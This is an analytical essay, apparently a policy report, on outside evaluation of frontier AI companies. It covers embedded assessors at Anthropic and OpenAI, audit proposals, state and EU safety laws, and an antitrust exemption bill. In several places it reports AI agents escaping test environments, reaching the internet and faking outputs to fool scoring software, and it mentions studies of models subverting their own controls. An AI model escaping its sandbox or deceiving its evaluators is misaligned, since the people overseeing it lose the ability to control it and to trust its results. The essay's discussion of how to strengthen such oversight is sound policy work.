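Anthropic's public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and the company privately thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the private version would have given readers a different impression. Neither a rival nor anyone scoring public documents could have found this out. It is the best example so far of what an embedded assessor can add.

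The same assessment also shows the arrangement's main weakness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because competitors could use a description of how to speed up AI research. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust that METR chose well among them, much as they had to trust Amodei about DeepSeek, although METR has no product competing with Anthropic's.

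### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject.

Apollo Research has the longest assignment of the evaluators with a published timetable. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI several times before, so it knows the models well but also has a relationship to protect.

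METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who publishes as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but outside evaluators don't usually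 have a client that might still want to buy them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of one agreement. From early December, the nonprofit's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and some safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no fee, although OpenAI pays for the computing.

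Transluce controls what goes into its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is hard to reconcile with the argument for embedding, which is partly that companies may use dangerous models internally long before the public hears of them. But the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disagreements there.

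OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors had already included time to fix problems before the public reads about them. That is ordinary good practice for a security hole that an attacker could use. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance warning of such holes, but treats flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category. If assessors find that OpenAI's tests miss deception, a delay mainly protects OpenAI, while customers keep using the models without knowing about the problem.

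Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means that if an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, and no record exists, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report.

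In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and this kind of rule makes that harder. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

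OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which he takes as a sign of retreat. That may be premature, because OpenAI calls this a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. None of the four appears to have published findings under these agreements by early December, when Transluce's staff were only due to start.

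### The dismissals of October 2026

Embedded assessors need employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made some employees more cautious. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

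OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini, 2026). It gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

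In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, or any foul play in their dealings with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

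Korbak's account supports the claim that OpenAI fired him for talking to outside evaluators, but it is too simple to give that reason for all three researchers' dismissals. Wang's stated reason was different, and OpenAI's public explanation doesn't mention METR. OpenAI's statement and Korbak's could both be true, since someone whose job is to share information with an evaluator can still share something without permission. To judge this, outsiders would need to see what he sent and what OpenAI had authorised. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss dismissals, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to present themselves well.

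The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. It gave its four assessors narrower access than Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that the dismissals were the reason. Whether or not Korbak's account is right, an OpenAI employee who has read it may now want written permission before answering an assessor's question.

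### How the forms compare

| Form | What it sees | Who chose it | Who pays | Who can block or edit | Same test for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from public documents | Only what companies publish | The rater | Mostly donors | Nobody at the company | Yes |
| Contracted testers | Models before release | The developer | Often the developer, in money or computing | The developer reviews drafts | Not usually |
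| Government institutes | Public models; unreleased ones by agreement | The government | Taxpayers | The government; the developer, in its own card | Sometimes |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and private reports | Anthropic | Donors, plus free model use | Anthropic can redact but not block | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | No |

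The evaluators that see the most also depend the most on the company's permission. Ratings based on public documents don't have a rival's commercial motive behind them and can't single out one company, but readers learn nothing new from them about internal conduct. Government institutes also have no product to sell, and they can run real tests, but they have political interests of their own.

Contracted testers and embedded assessors can check whether a charge is true, where rivals can only guess. An embedded assessor could probably have found out in a day whether xAI had tested Grok 4 before releasing it. Unlike a rival, though, an evaluator that needs to be invited back gains by being too mild, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise. METR's doubts about Anthropic's February report, for example, are stronger evidence than its agreement in November that the risks were low.

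A comparison between companies is the hardest thing to get from inside access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closest to providing one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on all four. But METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing.

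Without such comparisons, the most open company can look the worst. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, some people called for new rules on using AI to build more powerful AI, NPR reports. METR seems to have published no matching assessment of OpenAI or Google, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors or had only been more willing to be assessed.

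## What would let outside evaluation replace criticism by rivals

The obvious way to stop openness from counting against a company is to require every large developer to accept the same inspection, on terms it doesn't set. Two proposals from 2026 describe how this could work, and several governments have passed laws that go part of the way toward requiring it.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to check a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would see non-public information and cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft and tampering, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

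The paper mainly argues that a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. A developer may control its public chatbot tightly while its own staff use a riskier version. It may change a filter the week after the auditors leave, or guard its product well but leave the model's files easy to steal. Auditors should therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how people in the company make decisions. They should include hardware because records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company hasn't mentioned.

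Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, meaning how far a reader can rely on the result:

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through an API, some internal documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Any concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
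| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results | Problems in systems they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
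| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in 2027 if serious investment began quickly. METR's current arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to level 2, though it covers only a few questions, not the whole company.

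Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for higher levels. The largest developers can probably afford this, but they may struggle to find enough competent auditors.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. That rule would have changed the argument about Grok 4, where xAI could stay silent about its tests with few consequences. Several people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. Those organisations would presumably get more work if governments adopted its proposals, so its preference for private auditors over government inspectors should carry somewhat less weight.

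### Taking the choice of judge away from the company

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues are more worried about who controls the evaluators. An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. They describe how the industry could capture these bodies without bribing anyone.

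Developers choose most of their evaluators and sometimes pay them, so developers can shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies before 2008. The paper also cites a concern that evaluators and lab employees often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, so evaluators may overlook the same things as the employees. This problem also affects criticism by rivals, since a safety researcher at OpenAI probably has much the same outlook as one at Anthropic.

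The proposed remedy works in steps:

1. The law makes companies pay into a common fund, much as American drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations are qualified, and for what kind of work.
3. Those organisations bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The plan goes on record before testing starts.
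4. A committee assigns the work. The company can object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it can't choose.
5. An arbitrator with binding powers settles disputes about access. If information is still missing, the evaluator can report that the evidence is insufficient, so a company can't pass by withholding it.
6. The fund pays for completed stages of work, whatever the result.

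The company and the oversight body would get the full evaluation report, and a regulator or court would get it when something needed correcting. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymized trends across companies. That could be less than METR publishes now. For example, METR's finding about the speed-up of Anthropic's research might have stayed in the confidential report.

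The two papers also differ on what a verdict should cover. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular system in a particular use, never to a developer or brand in general. Rivals usually attack the company, so such an evaluation could not establish whether xAI was "reckless". But Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to study everyday harms, so it could cover some complaints that audits focused on catastrophes would leave out, such as Barak's about companion characters.

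Most of the institutions in this plan don't exist yet. Its authors work for evaluation organisations, including Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they too stand to gain from a bigger market for evaluation. The fund is still the best idea in either paper for dealing with leniency, because an evaluator that doesn't need the company's invitation has much less to lose by being harsh.

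### What the law requires so far

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027. From January 2028, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework and published what the Act requires. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to do so on its premises and without copying them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted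 version and state the type of each redaction and the reason for it. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement Kalkar and colleagues blame for the failure of the rating agencies. The audit also measures compliance, which is easy when a framework is full of phrases like "may consider". Even the state receives a redacted copy.

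New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Much of the tech industry also fought the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI didn't.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Charnock and colleagues note that companies that sign the code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code makes exceptions, for instance when a company has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. Results go mainly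 to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see little of them.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement since August 2026 | Model evaluations and incident reports; the Commission can run its own evaluations |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days; no audit |
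| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's; no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar, plus an annual audit and incident reports within 72 hours |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Official recognition for evaluators, which no developer has to use |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in the US Congress, introduced in July 2026 | An assessment every six months by a federally licensed evaluator |

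Disclosure laws have already let someone other than a rival make an accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, and it believed this one couldn't. The group could make its case because the framework was public, but it couldn't test OpenAI's belief about the model, whereas a level 2 auditor could have.

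These laws also cover what companies say about themselves. Illinois bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover statements about a competitor's models.

### Reporting a rival's fault without publicity

A company that finds a fault in a competitor's model could report it privately instead of posting about it, following Project Zero's practice of coordinated disclosure. For example, it could send the competitor a prompt that reliably gets past the model's safeguards and set a deadline for fixing the problem. It should also warn other developers whose models fail in the same way, because publishing a fix for one model could expose the rest.

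For outside evaluation to replace criticism by rivals, there has to be a channel that the criticised company will listen to. Just Security describes information-sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk's SpaceXAI, the company that OpenAI and Anthropic staff criticised most loudly in 2025, isn't a member. The forum would have been the easiest place for those staff to raise their concerns privately.

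Testers may also need legal protection. Probing a model for dangerous answers can break its terms of use, and the developer can then close the tester's account or threaten to sue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning rules that protect people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want to limit this protection to testers who follow established good practice. If the tester is a competitor, that condition would have to include a ban on using the answers to train its own models, or it could pass off distillation as safety research.

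A rival can also go to a regulator. California must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and Illinois must do the same. Reports in Illinois are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But officials there must review developers' reports about their own models, while they only "may" review reports from the public, which would probably include a competitor's tip.

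Antitrust law is the remaining worry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working with competitors on safety could bring scrutiny from regulators. Just Security points out that official guidance often takes months, which is too slow to help during an incident. Telling one competitor about one flaw is unlikely to be illegal, but lawyers would find it harder to approve regular exchanges about unreleased models.

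The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would create a two-part exemption. Companies could share information or assistance about certain serious risks, including weapons, theft of models and AI that escapes its developer's control. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that their purpose was safety, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose.

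The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the practices that stay illegal, but the sentence about them in the bill itself applies only to sharing information. For agreements to hold back a model, the public would rely on the purpose test, the notice and the government's power to seek a court injunction. The notices would be secret, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay a product, or why.

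AIP's page tracking the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after its introduction on 23 July. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold reported in September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Google supports the Schiff-Banks bill, according to Senator Banks's office (2026), but the Trump administration has called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The information-sharing half seems worth passing on its own. It would let OpenAI tell Anthropic exactly how its agents got out, and it gives the companies much less room to protect their market than an agreement about release dates would.

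### Two cases

The designs would have performed very differently on the missing Grok 4 report and on the test escapes:

| Who is looking | Missing Grok 4 report, July 2025 | Test escapes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Noticed within days | Had no way to find them |
| A disclosure law like SB 53 | A breach on release day | Probably no duty to report |
| A broader incident law | Wouldn't apply | Perhaps mid-June for OpenAI; no help until Anthropic looked |
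| A level 2 audit | Could settle whether xAI had tested | A fair chance, depending on what the auditors checked |
| Illinois's annual audit | The following spring | The following spring, if the company's framework covered such tests |

If SB 53 had already applied when Grok 4 came out, xAI would have had to publish a report by the day of release. If xAI counted as a large developer, the report would also have had to summarize its risk assessments and their results. California's attorney general could have acted without waiting for a competitor to complain. But according to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a thin report might have satisfied it. The public would have learned more about xAI's tests than it did that July, but would still have had to rely on the company's own account.

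Level 1 auditors would very likely have found that Grok 4 answered plain requests about nerve agents. Level 2 auditors could have repeated some of xAI's own tests and read its release records, and so told the public whether the testing had happened. An annual audit could do this too, but much later. If the audit covers a calendar year and takes two months, and the company publishes it a month after that, a fault present at the 9 July launch would become public at the end of March. That is almost nine months after the launch, whereas Barak and Marks complained within about a week.

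The escapes are a harder test for incident-reporting laws. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the California governor's emergency office said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

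Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The faked outputs that METR and Redwood later found strengthen the case that the fourth category applied. But the agents seem to have been fooling the scoring software more than people, and the requirement about catastrophe is still hard to meet.

The two lawyers want companies to report a loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, and want agencies to be able to adjust the definition. This would have made almost no difference to how soon the attack on Hugging Face was reported, because OpenAI went public within two days of working out what had happened. But if the warning signs in late May had triggered a 15-day reporting deadline, the state would have known by mid-June, about a month before the attack. The public might still have heard nothing, since states can keep such reports confidential.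 In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A reporting duty couldn't have exposed Anthropic's break-ins, because the company didn't know about them. An auditor might have found them, but reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor way to do it. If six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched contained a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one, and an auditor would have needed to read around 15,000 for a 50 per cent chance. Checking whether the test environment could reach the internet would have taken much less work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors test the restrictions on a company's AI agents directly. Such a test could have revealed the open connection before any model used it, provided the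 assessors also looked at tests run with contractors.

### Why rivals should still be able to speak

Rivals found nothing in the second case, but they were useful afterwards. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the questions that helped people understand the Hugging Face attack came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Few other people know enough to ask them. Competitors also have a reason to look for problems without outside funding, and they can publish the same day without permission from the company they are criticising. An auditor may need months, may have agreed not to examine the most embarrassing question, and may overlook the same problems as the rest of the industry.

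The best reply is that rivals are suited to finding faults but not to judging them. In the earlier example, a rival's accusation raised a reader's confidence in a fault from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose an independent evaluator then tests for the fault, using a test that confirms 90 per cent of real faults and 5 per cent of imaginary ones. A positive result raises the reader's confidence to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or about 96 per cent. Without the accusation, the same result would have raised it to about 95 per cent. So once there is a proper test, the accusation adds almost nothing to the reader's confidence. It still helps the evaluator decide where to look, which matters a great deal when there are thousands of places to look and few evaluators.

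In practice, a company with a complaint would hand over its full test records, including the results for its own models. An evaluator that neither company had chosen would repeat the test and publish the outcome. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for replication and incident response, and the companies that pay would have no veto. A well-documented complaint from a rival could be one of the grounds for releasing the money. Similarly, Britain's financial regulator can order an independent review of a firm and make the firm pay for it.

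Companies might use this procedure to burden each other with complaints. Requiring them to publish their own results on every test would discourage this, and the evaluator could also report how many of each company's complaints had failed. No test can establish that a competitor is "authoritarian", or that advertising will corrupt a chatbot in five years, so companies will continue to argue about such accusations in public.

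The evaluator would also need a deadline, after which the rival could publish its evidence. Otherwise, a fault reported privately could stay secret. Some warnings shouldn't wait for the deadline. Grok 4 was already giving customers instructions for nerve agents when Barak wrote about it, and xAI had no auditor he could have told.
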